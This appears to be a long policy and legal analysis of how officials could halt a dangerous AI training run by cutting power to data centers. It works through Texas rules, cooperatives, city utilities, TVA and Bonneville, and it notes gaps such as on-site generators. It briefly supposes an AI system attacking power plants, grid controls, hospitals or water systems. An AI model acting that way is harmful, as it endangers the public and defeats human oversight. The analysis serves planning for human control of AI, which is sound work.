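The commission adopted the main standards for connecting large loads on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its March draft and gave projects more time to meet deadlines for starting operation. The March draft had applied to new loads of 75 megawatts or more, the same threshold as in the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

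In July the commission approved rules on "ride-through," a data center's ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. When the voltage dips, a data center may switch to its own power to protect its servers. If many large sites do this at once, the sudden loss of demand can unbalance the grid. A member of the commission's staff wrote that there was "no debate" about the danger (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). A coordinated power cut could cause the same sudden loss, so ERCOT would want advance notice and might want to stagger the cut.

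The commission applied the co-location conditions in a July 2026 case about an AI data center next to a wind farm. It approved the project but required the site to curtail rapidly during grid emergencies and limited its participation in programs that pay customers to reduce demand. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could be an early template for similar sites. The Act lets the commission require a co-located customer to reduce load "during certain events," which could cover more than declared emergencies. However, the commission may impose only conditions needed to keep the system reliable.

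ERCOT has also created a way to curtail some large customers when there is no statewide shortage. Under a process called Batch Zero, approved in June 2026, it studies large projects together and decides how much power each location can support. According to the American Public Power Association, customers may be able to connect more easily if they let ERCOT curtail them when nearby transmission lines are overloaded. Those customers have agreed to interruptions in a wider range of conditions, but still only to protect the grid. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside this process.

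Commission chair Thomas Gleeson wrote in a July reply to a directive from the governor that the agencies were still developing the voluntary program (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*).

### Objections from the industry and the state's replies

Data center companies sell services that their customers expect to work at all hours, so a compulsory interruption is a serious problem for them. The Act partly addresses this concern. It exempts sites that were already connected, requires utilities to confer with the customer about load shedding where feasible, and allows sites with enough backup power to keep running in the earlier stages of an emergency.

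Money was a more immediate issue in the rulemaking. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned large customers in March that the draft standards would impose "substantial financial obligations" and disclosure requirements on them. The draft was meant to prevent the familiar problem of other customers having to pay for expensive lines that a utility built for a project that never opened. By September the commission had made concessions on the fee and the deadlines, but it still adopted binding standards.

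Some critics oppose special rules for data centers on principle. Texas Policy Research, a think tank that favors limited government, argues in *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers* that such rules could become templates for regulating other industries, and it prefers laws that treat all technologies alike. The load-shedding rule partly fits this preference, because it covers any new high-voltage customer outside the exempt groups. The commission responds that large computing sites create particular problems for the grid. It has asked legislators to clarify that it can set reliability requirements for these sites directly rather than through utilities.

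### Could Texas use these arrangements to halt an AI system?

Suppose federal officials want to stop a training run at a new 500-megawatt campus near Dallas on a mild day in April, when the grid has plenty of power. The campus connected in 2026, so its utility has a tested protocol for cutting it off. ERCOT can reach the utility within minutes. But no one has legal grounds under Senate Bill 6 to start the cutoff, because ERCOT is not shedding load and has not run short of market services.

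ERCOT could not easily get around this by declaring an emergency. Market participants follow the grid's condition closely, and the developer could show a court that there was no shortage. ERCOT's staff would also know the declaration was false and might refuse to act on it. If the AI system had attacked power plants or grid control systems, ERCOT might have a real emergency, but the Act's purpose would still be to keep the grid running, and the data center could use its own generators.

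The missing trigger is a smaller obstacle in Texas than it would be in a state with no such equipment, because a new order or statute could use protocols that utilities have already worked out for many new sites. Such a measure would help less at the older campuses, where officials would have to rely on the utility's existing switches and on staff who had not practiced the procedure.

### What the commission and the governor could add

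The commission has an emergency power over ERCOT that does not depend on a shortage. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Utils. Code Section 39.1514*, added in 2023, it can give ERCOT a verbal directive in urgent cases, including an imminent threat to public health or public safety, and put the directive in writing up to 72 hours after the situation ends. That is fast enough for a halt, but it is less clear that the commission could direct ERCOT to act outside its job of running the grid and its market. A utility that received the resulting instruction could reasonably ask what law required it to obey.

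An order to the utility itself might resolve that question. The Texas Legislature's *Utilities Code Chapter 15* lets the commission issue a cease-and-desist order without a hearing if a person's conduct "creates an immediate danger to the public safety." The commission can use this power only against those the state regulates under its electric utility laws, which probably excludes an AI company that only buys electricity. It would have to treat the utility's continued supply of power as the dangerous conduct, which is an awkward argument because the commission normally requires utilities to serve their customers.

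Such an order would stay in force until a hearing unless the commission suspended it. The affected company has 30 days to request a hearing, and the commission must then schedule one within 10 days unless both sides agree on another date. A court can suspend the order during an appeal. Most violations carry a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, which is small for a large utility, but a willful and knowing violation is a felony. The commission must serve the order by registered or certified mail, so the company could dispute when its duty to obey began.

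The governor has broader powers. The Texas Legislature's *Government Code Chapter 418*, known as the Texas Disaster Act, defines a disaster as the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe harm from "any natural or man-made cause," and its examples include a "cybersecurity event." An AI system breaking into hospitals or water systems would fit this definition fairly well. A training run that experts feared might produce a dangerous system would be a harder case, because the governor would have to find that the threat was imminent and describe the conditions behind it.

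The Act's separate "energy emergency" category would not help because it covers shortages of petroleum, natural gas and liquid fuels, not a data center whose power supply endangers the public.

Once the governor declares a disaster, executive orders under the Act have the force of law, and the governor commands the state agencies that have emergency duties. The declaration lasts up to 30 days, but the governor can renew it and the legislature can end it at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Texas Emergency Management and Homeland Security Statutory Authorities Summarized* lists further powers to suspend certain regulatory statutes, use the resources of the state and its political subdivisions, and commandeer private property with compensation.

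These powers could work differently for each type of utility. The governor might direct a city utility as a resource of a political subdivision, but might have to commandeer the substation of a private wires company or a cooperative. Commandeering the data center could be simpler. State officials could then order its staff to shut down both the servers and the generators without relying on electricity law. The owner would be entitled to compensation and would almost certainly challenge the order in court. The Act's broad wording gives the governor a serious argument, but its examples are mostly events such as floods, epidemics and riots, and a judge might hesitate to extend it to a private company's research.

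All of this depends on the governor's agreement. The US Constitution generally prevents the federal government from ordering state officials to carry out a federal program, so it could ask Texas to use its disaster powers but could not require it to. A willing governor could act quickly. On August 3, 2026, Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking to connect, and to let no project move forward until they had finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The audited queue totaled 474 gigawatts, more than five times ERCOT's 2024 peak. However, the directive held back only projects waiting for power and did not disconnect any that already had it.

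The legislature could settle much of the uncertainty when it meets in January 2027. The commission and ERCOT have asked it for clearer authority over data centers and for mandatory registration, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). They also want an existing law on foreign threats to critical infrastructure to cover large data centers. These requests concern the grid's reliability and security. Before the same system could be used against a dangerous AI, legislators would have to add a trigger that does not depend on the grid's condition, and apply the order to on-site generators and to data centers that connected before 2026.

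## Who can give orders to cooperatives and municipal utilities?

At most cooperatives and city utilities, the general manager, who answers to a local board or council, can have a data center disconnected. Section 201(f) exempts most of these utilities from FERC's ordinary authority. Some state commissions regulate cooperatives, but few have much authority over city utilities or public utility districts. Officials planning a halt would have to account for these utilities, because a few of them supply very large groups of data centers in Virginia, Oregon, California and Washington.

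### Boards, councils and commissioners

A cooperative's members elect its directors, who set its operating policies. Duck River Electric Membership Corporation's *Service Policies* (2023) describe this arrangement at a Tennessee cooperative. Electric cooperatives normally give each member one vote, however much electricity the member buys, so a data center that uses most of the power can't outvote the households around it.

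In some cities the council governs the municipal utility directly, and in others, such as Memphis, an appointed board does. Utility staff still make many decisions. In Hermiston, Oregon, the council approves the utility's policies, but the superintendent can approve changes to operating procedures, according to Hermiston Energy Services.

A public utility district (PUD) is a separate local government that provides services such as electricity, and local voters elect its commissioners. Its general manager may have considerable discretion. In Washington State, for example, Pend Oreille PUD's *Electric Service Rates and Credit Policy* (2026) gives the general manager the final decision in disputes over what the policy means, and requires staff to apply it consistently with any applicable "laws, regulations, or orders."

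### Which states regulate them

Several states regulate cooperatives, although people often describe both cooperatives and municipal utilities as unregulated. One of these states is Virginia, the country's largest data center market. Code of Virginia's *§ 56-231.34. Regulation by Commission* puts a cooperative's regulated services under the State Corporation Commission "in the same manner and to the same extent" as those of other utilities. Code of Virginia's *§ 56-585.3. Regulation of cooperative rates after rate caps* covers rates, terms and conditions, although it restricts when the commission can make a cooperative change its rates. For example, in July 2026 the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC) asked the commission to approve new rate classes for its large customers (NOVEC, 2026).

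Other states give their commissions different powers. The Arkansas Public Service Commission regulates 17 local cooperatives and one that generates and transmits power for others, but no municipal utilities. Oklahoma lets cooperatives opt out of price regulation, and most have. Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Electric Utility* says the commission still regulates their reliability, but that state law bars it from regulating municipal utilities. Iowa does not treat its 45 cooperatives and 135 municipal utilities as rate-regulated, but Iowa Utilities Commission's *Authority over Iowa electric utilities* lists the commission's limited powers over their service, safety and engineering.

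The number of states that regulate cooperatives depends on what counts as regulation, and it can change as cooperatives opt out. The Department of Energy's *PURPA 2009* (2009) lists utilities by state and notes which ones had their rates set by a state commission. These included cooperatives in Alaska and Arizona, as well as Anchorage's city utility. The list is too old to give a current total. Today, Virginia, Arkansas, Oklahoma and Iowa have some authority over cooperatives, ranging from full rate regulation to a limited role in service and safety.

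Authority over rates would not help much in a halt, since a commission that can reject a price increase may have no power to order a disconnection. Authority over service is closer to what officials would need, but commissions normally use it to make utilities keep customers connected. Virginia's commission supervises the retail service of both the private utilities and the cooperatives, so it could address all of them together. It would still need a legal reason to cut off a customer that had paid its bills and caused no trouble on the grid.

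### Four utilities with many data centers

Data centers use a large share of the electricity at each of the four utilities below. NOVEC (2025), Silicon Valley Power and Grant PUD reported their own shares, and the cooperative lender CoBank reported Umatilla's.

| Utility | Who governs it | Data centers' share of its electricity |
|---|---|---|
| NOVEC, Virginia | Board elected by members | 69% (August 2024 to July 2025) |
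| Umatilla Electric Cooperative, Oregon | Board elected by members | 80–85% |
| Silicon Valley Power, California | Santa Clara City Council | 60% |
| Grant PUD, Washington | Commissioners elected by county voters | About 37% (2025) |

#### NOVEC

NOVEC sells more electricity than any other local cooperative in the country. In September 2025 it served more than 60 data centers with a combined load of about 1,300 megawatts. NOVEC's *Future Ready* counts nearly 100 data center accounts, up from 14 in 2015, though one site may have several accounts.

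NOVEC's *Terms and Conditions for Providing Electric Service* (2024) let the cooperative cut off a customer at any time and without notice "when ordered by authorities having jurisdiction." Another clause frees it from liability if it interrupts service by order of governmental authorities. Neither clause mentions a board vote, so the general manager could probably act on a valid order and inform the directors afterward.

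The document's definitions do not explain which authorities have "jurisdiction," and a letter from a federal department might not qualify. NOVEC's lawyers would want to know which law gave the sender power over a retail customer. The liability clause is worded more loosely and does not mention jurisdiction, but a manager would be unwise to rely on it if the order looked doubtful.

NOVEC might also cut power without an order. Its terms allow an interruption for war, riot, fire or "any other cause where the Cooperative believes it is necessary" to shut off part of its system to protect the public. Read literally, that could cover a dangerous AI system. But courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific examples before it, and these examples are all familiar physical or civil emergencies. A manager who used the clause to stop a training run would expose the cooperative to considerable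 legal risk.

The board can revise the terms, which NOVEC files with the state commission. In October 2024, the commission's staff accepted a revision "for informational purposes only" because it just updated the terms to match new statutes. A clause about dangerous AI would be a much larger change, and the data centers would probably contest it.

NOVEC may also require a large customer to sign an individual contract, which could add conditions on disconnection. The nearby Rappahannock Electric Cooperative requires one for every big data center. Its service agreement follows the cooperative's general terms and the relevant rate schedule, according to a document the cooperative gave PJM. Officials would need to check the individual contract as well as the public terms, preferably before an emergency.

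#### Umatilla

Umatilla Electric Cooperative's load in eastern Oregon grew from about 300 megawatts in 2016 to about 1,400 in 2026, according to CoBank. The cooperative serves the state's largest data centers, all of which Amazon owns, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2026).

In a June 2026 presentation to a state advisory committee, Umatilla Electric Cooperative (2026) said, "Community members are our regulator." The cooperative was arguing for its independence and warned that regulation might have unintended consequences. A request to disconnect a site would naturally go to its chief executive, Robert Echenrode, or its board. Amazon's lawyers would then compare the request with the company's service agreement.

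Cutting the grid supply would probably not stop the computing, because Amazon has very many diesel generators there. OPB calculated that if the cooperative's whole territory lost power, these generators would emit about twice as much pollution each hour as all the cars and trucks on Oregon's roads. Amazon considers such a wide blackout highly unlikely, but an order to cut power to all of its sites at once could have much the same effect. The cooperative's own members would breathe the smoke, so its board would have good reason to ask for the generators to be shut down too.

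Umatilla has some contractual influence over large customers' backup generators. According to CoBank, a large customer needs written consent to install generation connected to the cooperative's system. The customer may run backup generators only occasionally and must report doing so in advance or within 24 hours. These terms might let the cooperative object to weeks of running on diesel, but its crews don't control the generators.

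Since one company owns the largest sites, officials could also take their order straight to Amazon.

#### Santa Clara

Silicon Valley Power is a department of the City of Santa Clara, so the city council has authority over it and the city's managers supervise its staff. In *AI Energy Impacts*, its director, Procos (2026), reported a peak demand of 746 megawatts and 58 data centers in a territory of about 19 square miles. Another of the utility's documents gives the number of data centers as 55.

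Most of these sites are probably too small, and have too many users, to be good targets for a power cut. Together they use 60% of the utility's electricity, an average of less than 10 megawatts per site. Procos told state legislators in January 2026 that the sites were typically in the range of 50 to 100 megawatts, the American Public Power Association reported. They can't all draw that much, because 55 sites at 50 megawatts each would need 2,750 megawatts, almost four times the whole city's peak. Procos may have meant the newer sites, or the capacity that customers have reserved. He also said that most of the data centers focus on cloud services, and many belong to companies that rent space to others. Disconnecting one of those buildings could shut down many businesses unrelated to the AI system.

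The council could direct its own department to disconnect a site. The most likely legal basis is the California Emergency Services Act, which lets a city proclaim a local emergency and issue orders to protect life and property. California's open-meeting law, the Brown Act, normally requires 24 hours' notice for a special council meeting, but in an emergency the council can meet with about one hour's notice to the press, or less in the most extreme cases. If the council has already authorized an official to proclaim an emergency, it may not have to meet first, but it would have to ratify the proclamation within a week.

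As under the Texas Disaster Act, it is unclear whether "emergency" here covers an AI system that has not yet hurt anyone. A city attorney would have to decide within a few hours, probably while on the phone with the data center's lawyers.

#### Grant County

Grant PUD serves eight data center operators in central Washington that together used an average of about 280 megawatts in 2025. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission does not regulate Grant PUD. In *UTC to host technical conference on large energy loads on April 27*, the commission says the private utilities it regulates have not seen the growth in large loads that other parts of the state have.

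In March 2025, the district's elected commissioners limited the growth of data center demand, according to Columbia Basin Herald's *Grant PUD places limits on electrical demand from data centers* (2025). They also approved new rates for large customers that took effect in April 2026 and needed no state approval, according to Grant PUD's *Large Load Customer* (2026). These decisions show that a district can restrict a powerful group of customers, although limiting growth is much less drastic than disconnecting an existing site.

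Grant PUD's commissioners could meet quickly. They may call a special meeting at any time for purposes that Washington's Open Public Meetings Act allows (Grant PUD, 2026). The Act normally requires 24 hours' notice, but a public body can skip the notice if waiting would make injury or property damage more likely. The commissioners can also delegate authority, and in August 2026 they were considering a resolution to let the general manager approve certain policies. An emergency disconnection policy, adopted in advance, could similarly let the manager act before the commissioners meet.

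One recent arrangement might also let the district influence on-site generation. Grant PUD (2026) reported that in January 2026 the commissioners authorized general manager John Mertlich to sign two agreements for a temporary gas plant at a data center in Quincy. The district would buy the plant's power from VoltaGrid and supply the data center's owner, Vantage, under a retail agreement. Whether the district could stop the plant would depend on the wording of the two agreements.

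### The wholesale suppliers above them

Many local utilities do not generate their own electricity. Groups of cooperatives often own a generation and transmission cooperative, which buys or produces power and sells it to them wholesale. The *Electric Co-op Fact Sheet* from NRECA, the cooperatives' national association, lists 63 of these suppliers and 832 local distributors as members. Cities form joint agencies for the same purpose, such as the Oklahoma Municipal Power Authority. An official might hope to send one order to the supplier instead of a separate order to each local utility.

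A supplier usually can't cut power to just one retail customer, because it delivers electricity in bulk to a substation and the local utility distributes it from there. If the supplier opened the breaker at the substation, it could black out a hospital and several thousand homes along with the data center.

Very large data centers can be an exception, because they often have their own substations. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *Large Power and Dedicated Facilities Schedule LP-DF* (2026) applies to customers above 25 megawatts that take power through dedicated facilities fed from lines of at least 115 kilovolts. The company that owns the line into such a substation might be able to disconnect the data center without affecting nearby homes. But several data centers may share one substation, and the line's owner would need its own legal authority to disconnect them.

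Canceling the wholesale contract would not cut off the data center's electricity either. The local utility would have to buy replacement power or pay for the shortfall. The supplier could pressure the utility in this way, but the bills would arrive long after an AI emergency had ended.

Some large data centers also no longer get their power from a cooperative's usual supplier. Umatilla used to belong to a generation cooperative that supplied all its power under an all-requirements contract. Rapid data center growth made this arrangement risky for the other members, so Umatilla left and began buying power in the wholesale market. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative uses an affiliate, Hyperscale Energy Services, to buy power for its data centers, and says the state commission approved their agreement. An order to a traditional supplier could therefore fail to reach these data centers at all.

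If the federal Bonneville Power Administration stopped selling power to Umatilla, farms and households would lose more of their usual supply than Amazon's data centers would. Bonneville's *Provider of Choice Long-Term (19 year) Contracts Customer Products List* (2026) lists Umatilla as a long-term wholesale customer. But according to the cooperative's June presentation, its data centers have only a limited right to low-cost federal hydropower, and it meets their growth from other sources.

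### Would small local bodies act faster?

A small utility has fewer people to persuade. Officials could call the general manager, who might know the substation and the crew personally, and a board of five or seven people can meet by video within an hour if its rules allow. A large private utility might first have to consult several layers of managers and lawyers. NOVEC's published terms already let it cut power without notifying the customer.

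This advantage depends on the manager believing that the order is lawful. A utility with little legal staff may have nobody who can judge an unfamiliar federal order at night, and a nervous manager's safest choice is to wait for a court or the state's attorney general. The four utilities above are large enough to get competent advice quickly, but the problem would be worse at a small rural cooperative that had recently connected its first AI campus. Umatilla itself had to bring in outside experts before it could buy power in the wholesale market, and it now has three full-time employees for power supply and transmission. A cooperative that received an emergency order would not have the years that Umatilla had to build this expertise.

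Financial dependence might also make a board reluctant, especially where one company buys most of the power. But a brief power cut would cost the cooperative less than the shares in the table suggest. Wholesale power makes up 86% of Umatilla's spending, and the cooperative charges large customers only what it costs to serve them. When a data center stops using electricity, much of that spending stops too, and the customer covers any loss on power already bought. Umatilla also charges $1.24 a month for delivery per kilovolt-ampere of installed transformer capacity, however much electricity the customer uses. A campus with 500,000 kilovolt-amperes of capacity would owe $620,000 a month even if it were idle, unless its contract excused payment during a government-ordered outage.

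Other utilities have similar protections. NOVEC has assigned data centers more than $1.7 billion in upfront costs for dedicated equipment, and Rappahannock requires collateral and a minimum monthly charge. These terms are designed to protect other customers if a data center closes or never opens, but they would also reduce the damage from an ordered shutdown.

In Santa Clara the money also supports the city government. Silicon Valley Power's *Data Centers in the City of Santa Clara* reports that the utility contributes about $33 million a year to the city's general fund, about $16 million of it from data centers. The data center share averages less than $1,000 a day for each of the 55 sites, so the council could easily afford to disconnect one for a week. It would worry more about a lawsuit, or about companies moving to a city that seemed less likely to cut their power.

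A long halt would be harder for the cooperative to withstand. If Amazon closed its Umatilla sites permanently, the cooperative would lose most of its sales and have far more staff and equipment than its remaining members needed. Its directors might therefore accept a three-day order but fight one with no end date.

None of this gives utilities in different states a common superior. Suppose the officials' list has one site each in NOVEC's territory, Santa Clara and Grant County. The Virginia cooperative, the California city and the Washington district would each have to decide whether the order bound it, and their lawyers could disagree. Virginia's commission could help only with NOVEC. The governors of California and Washington have their own emergency powers, but each would have to agree to use them.

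This division hampers even ordinary planning for data centers. The Regulatory Assistance Project (2026), which advises energy regulators, urged decision-makers to ensure that private, cooperative and municipal utilities coordinate with each other and across regions, because large loads have effects beyond a single service territory. Its suggestions include working groups to share information. These groups could also agree in advance on whom to call and how to verify an order, but they could not make a reluctant board comply.

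## Could Washington act through TVA and Bonneville?

The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the Bonneville Power Administration, so it could try to cut off a data center through them without the agreement of a state or a private utility. This would be most practical at sites that buy power directly from TVA, as a new xAI campus in Memphis is due to. At most other sites in the two regions, a city utility or cooperative delivers the power. Neither agency has clear legal authority to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing. Together, the two agencies probably reach 5% to 20% of the country's major AI sites.

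### Who can give TVA an order?

Congress created TVA in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and develop the Tennessee Valley, partly in the interest of national defense. TVA (2026) describes itself as a self-supporting corporate agency of the United States that delivers energy to about 10 million people in seven states. It funds its operations from electricity sales and receives no annual appropriation.

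The U.S. Code's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* puts TVA under a board of nine directors, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Five directors make a quorum. The board sets rates and hires a chief executive, whom it can dismiss at will. The Act gives the President a few specific powers, such as certifying that the military urgently needs TVA electricity, but no general power to tell TVA which customers to serve.

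The President can fire directors, though. In March 1938, Franklin Roosevelt removed the chairman, Arthur E. Morgan, after three days of hearings, and sent Congress the record in *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (1938). Morgan sued for his salary and for a ruling that his removal was unlawful. The TVA Act mentions only two ways to remove a director. Congress can remove one by concurrent resolution, and the President must remove one who has used political tests in hiring. The courts nevertheless sided with Roosevelt. Judge Simons wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940).

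President Trump used the same power in 2025 to fire two directors within a week, including the chair, Joe Ritch, which left the board without a quorum, according to WFAE's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members* (2025). E&E News' *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions* calls the firings "perfectly legal" but says they effectively stopped the board from making any significant policy or project decision. A third firing that spring left three directors, according to RTO Insider's *Trump Nominates Four to TVA Board of Directors*. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that considers TVA nominees, said TVA needed a quorum to approve large power loads, among other things (Capito, 2025).

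The Senate confirmed four new TVA directors in December 2025, about five months after Trump nominated them, and they took office in January, the American Public Power Association reported. That brought the board to seven. If four of the seven opposed a halt and the President fired them, the remaining three could not hold a valid vote. He would have to persuade at least some of the opponents or wait for the Senate to confirm replacements.

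A single disconnection might not need a board vote. TVA kept operating through the nine months its board lacked a quorum because its managers run daily operations, and the chief executive could probably tell the control room to open a breaker. But if the chief executive refused, the Act gives the board the power to dismiss them. If the board also lacked a quorum, the President would have no quick remedy under the Act.

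In practice a President would probably have a friendlier board. Mitch Graves, one of the four new directors, was chair by August 2026, and Mike Skaggs was interim chief executive. After the new members arrived, the board voted unanimously to keep running two coal plants that TVA had planned to close, according to Power 107's *TVA to keep two coal-fired power plants operating indefinitely*. Appointments can change TVA's policy over several months, but an emergency halt would depend on how the people already in office responded that day.

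TVA's board could meet quickly. The federal open-meeting law normally requires a week's notice, but a majority of the directors can vote to meet sooner. TVA's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026) gave a week's notice of the August 2026 meeting and scheduled two hours for public comment.

### From TVA to the customer

TVA runs the high-voltage grid in its region and is the region's reliability coordinator. It sells most of its power wholesale to about 150 city utilities and cooperatives, which deliver it to homes and businesses. A smaller group of large customers buys directly from TVA. The Army post at Fort Campbell is one of them, according to WHOP's *TVA announces partnerships to grow energy independence and innovation*.

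The federal government sells power to its direct customers and operates the lines that feed their sites, so officials would not have to involve a state commission, a city council or a cooperative's board to cut that power.

TVA also has more influence over its local distributors than most wholesale suppliers have over theirs. The power-sale sections of the Tennessee Valley Authority Act, as printed in the 2008 U.S. Code, let the board write retail rates and other rules into its contracts, which can run for up to 20 years. A contract may let TVA cancel if the distributor breaks those rules. For many purposes, TVA does the job that a state commission does elsewhere.

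A distributor would also struggle to replace TVA's power. Most distributors' contracts have them buy all their power from TVA, and the Federal Power Act generally prevents FERC from making TVA carry an outside supplier's power to customers in its territory. Four distributors asked FERC in 2021 to open TVA's lines, and FERC refused. In return, Congress limits TVA and its distributors, with narrow exceptions, to selling in the area where they were the main supplier on July 1, 1957, plus a margin of about five miles. TVA therefore has strong control of supply, but almost entirely within its own territory.

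Control of supply still doesn't give TVA a right to have one retail customer disconnected. If TVA told Nashville's utility to drop a data center, the utility would check whether its contract allowed that demand. It might also find a clause that seemed to forbid the cutoff, because the Act says each contract with a city or cooperative must require it to sell power "without discrimination as between consumers of the same class." But the penalty in the same sentence applies to a discriminatory rate, rebate or special concession, so a court could easily decide that Congress was worried about favoritism in pricing and did not mean to prevent an emergency cutoff.

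### xAI in Memphis

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has two data center campuses in Memphis, and their power supply shows what TVA could and could not do. The first campus, on Paul R. Lowry Road, gets its grid power from Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility, which buys from TVA. The second, Colossus 2 on Tulane Road, is about to become a direct TVA customer.

In 2024, MLGW asked TVA for 150 megawatts for xAI's first campus. TVA's policy requires its board to approve any load above 100 megawatts, the Memphis Flyer reported. In a letter that August, MLGW (2024) urged the board to approve the power only if xAI agreed by contract to reduce stress on the grid, for example through a demand response program.

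The board approved the request in November. "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," said Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive at the time, although TVA could decide when and on what conditions, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). xAI had committed to install large batteries and to show that it could curtail its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* reported that a person familiar with the company's thinking had said xAI planned to cut its load to zero if the grid was stressed.

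Thirty minutes would be fast enough for almost any halt. But both statements were about a strained grid. If TVA sent its request at night when demand was low and the company suspected another motive, it could ask for evidence of strain. Even if the company complied fully, much of the computing might continue, because the batteries are there to keep the chips working while the site takes less power from TVA.

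On August 20, 2026, TVA's board approved another load above 100 megawatts. TVA's announcement did not name the customer, but the Memphis Commercial Appeal identified it as MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI will build the lines and transformers for the connection and pay TVA's new data center rate. On November 29, Elon Musk wrote that the site was being connected to TVA at 500 kilovolts and would get "almost a gigawatt" of additional power. TVA has not confirmed that figure or given a date.

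The board did not disclose the terms of the deal, including whether TVA can interrupt the service and for what reasons. The interruption terms matter a great deal for a halt, because this is the site where a federal agency would come closest to being able to cut the power on its own.

The campuses' main supply so far has been gas turbines, many of them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

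| Source of power | Size | Position in late 2026 | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLGW, for both campuses | Under 160 MW | In service | MLGW, possibly at TVA's request |
| Direct TVA connection to Colossus 2 | Above 100 MW approved; almost 1,000 MW according to Musk | Under way, with no public start date | TVA |
| SpaceXAI's gas turbines | 1,498 MW in mid-2026; about 1,200 MW permitted at Southaven | Temporary units at Southaven due to leave by July 2027 | SpaceXAI |

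The mid-2026 turbine total comes from Cleanview. Going by these capacities, the grid provided less than 10% of the Memphis supply that summer, so an order to TVA and MLGW would have been little more than an inconvenience. Some turbines may be spares, so capacity may overstate use, but the imbalance is too large for that to change the conclusion.

The grid's share of the power should grow, because SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines from Southaven between August 2026 and July 2027, according to Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026). If Musk's figure is right and the permitted plant is complete, the grid and the plant's turbines would each supply about half. TVA could then force a large reduction in computing, but the training run that officials wanted to stop might still continue on the remaining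 power.

### Could TVA defend the order in court?

TVA would have a better legal argument than FERC because Congress gave it broader purposes. FERC has to justify its orders in terms of electricity and its price. TVA's board can include in its power contracts any terms it considers "necessary or desirable" for carrying out the TVA Act, whose purposes include national defense. Congress also directed courts to interpret the Act liberally. A clause allowing disconnection when the President finds that an AI system threatens national security would be unusual, but it could plausibly fit that language.

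Such a clause would be easiest to add to new contracts, and TVA is signing them now. DiGangi (2026), in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*, reported one in November. A customer with an existing long-term contract could refuse the change. TVA would also have to consider whether data center companies would take their business to regions without such a clause.

Without a clause, officials would have to rely on the Act itself. One section reserves the government's right to take over TVA's property for "war purposes," but only in a war or a national emergency that Congress has declared. A presidential declaration would not be enough. The government would also have to pay damages to any party whose power contract it broke. That section will not help stop a training run overnight, but it shows that Congress expected customers to be compensated even in wartime.

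SpaceXAI could sue TVA for breach of contract, since the TVA Act lets people sue TVA in its own name. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a case about a boating accident involving a TVA power line, the Supreme Court ruled that TVA can generally be sued over its commercial activities just as a private power company can. The Court left more room for immunity when TVA acts in a distinctively governmental role, so TVA would want to describe the cutoff as a security measure. SpaceXAI would reply that TVA is a power supplier and that Congress never asked it to regulate AI.

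The company could also argue that it had a right to be heard before the cutoff. The leading case involves the same city utility. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that customers in Tennessee had a property interest in continued service because state law allowed a utility to cut them off only for good cause. The utility therefore had to offer them a way to dispute the cutoff beforehand. But *Craft* concerned a billing dispute, and courts have long allowed governments to act first and hold the hearing afterward when public safety is at stake. A judge who believed the danger was real would probably let the power stay off for a few days. If the evidence was classified or speculative, the company would have a fair chance of getting an order to restore service.

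### Bonneville's place in the Energy Department

The chain of command at Bonneville is shorter. It has been part of the Department of Energy since 1977, and the Secretary appoints the Administrator who runs it. Under the department's founding law, the Secretary exercises Bonneville's functions through the Administrator. Because Bonneville has no board that could object or lose its quorum, an instruction could get from the Secretary's office to Bonneville's control center within minutes.

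It is hard to see what that instruction would usefully accomplish. Bonneville sells power from 31 federal dams and one nuclear plant, mainly to public utility districts, city utilities and cooperatives in the Northwest. It once had a large group of direct industrial customers, most of them aluminum smelters, but the Northwest Power Act of 1980 prohibited it from selling directly to new ones. An AI company almost certainly couldn't sign a supply contract with Bonneville like the one SpaceXAI has arranged with TVA.

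The same Act discourages local utilities from using cheap federal power for data centers. Bonneville treats a facility as a "new large single load" if it adds 10 average megawatts or more (87,600 megawatt-hours a year) to a utility's demand within 12 months. A modern AI data center can easily exceed that. The utility can ask Bonneville to serve the load, but at a separate rate based on the cost of new supply. Many utilities buy from the market instead.

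### Why stopping the sale would not stop the chips

Umatilla Electric Cooperative already buys most of the power for Amazon's data centers around Boardman and Hermiston, Oregon, from sources other than Bonneville. In Grant County, Washington, the local utility district owns two large dams on the Columbia River and depends even less on Bonneville.

A utility that relied wholly on federal power would not lose electricity immediately either, because every breaker would stay closed and power flows until someone opens the circuit. Bonneville balances supply and demand across much of the region from second to second, so it would probably have to cover the shortfall from its own dams.

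### Bonneville's transmission lines

Bonneville is much better placed to do that than to win a dispute over supply. It owns more than 15,000 miles of line, about three-quarters of the high-voltage transmission in its territory. Power that Umatilla buys from a private generator may still have to cross Bonneville's lines to reach Amazon, so a break in those lines would affect the data centers regardless of who sold the electricity.

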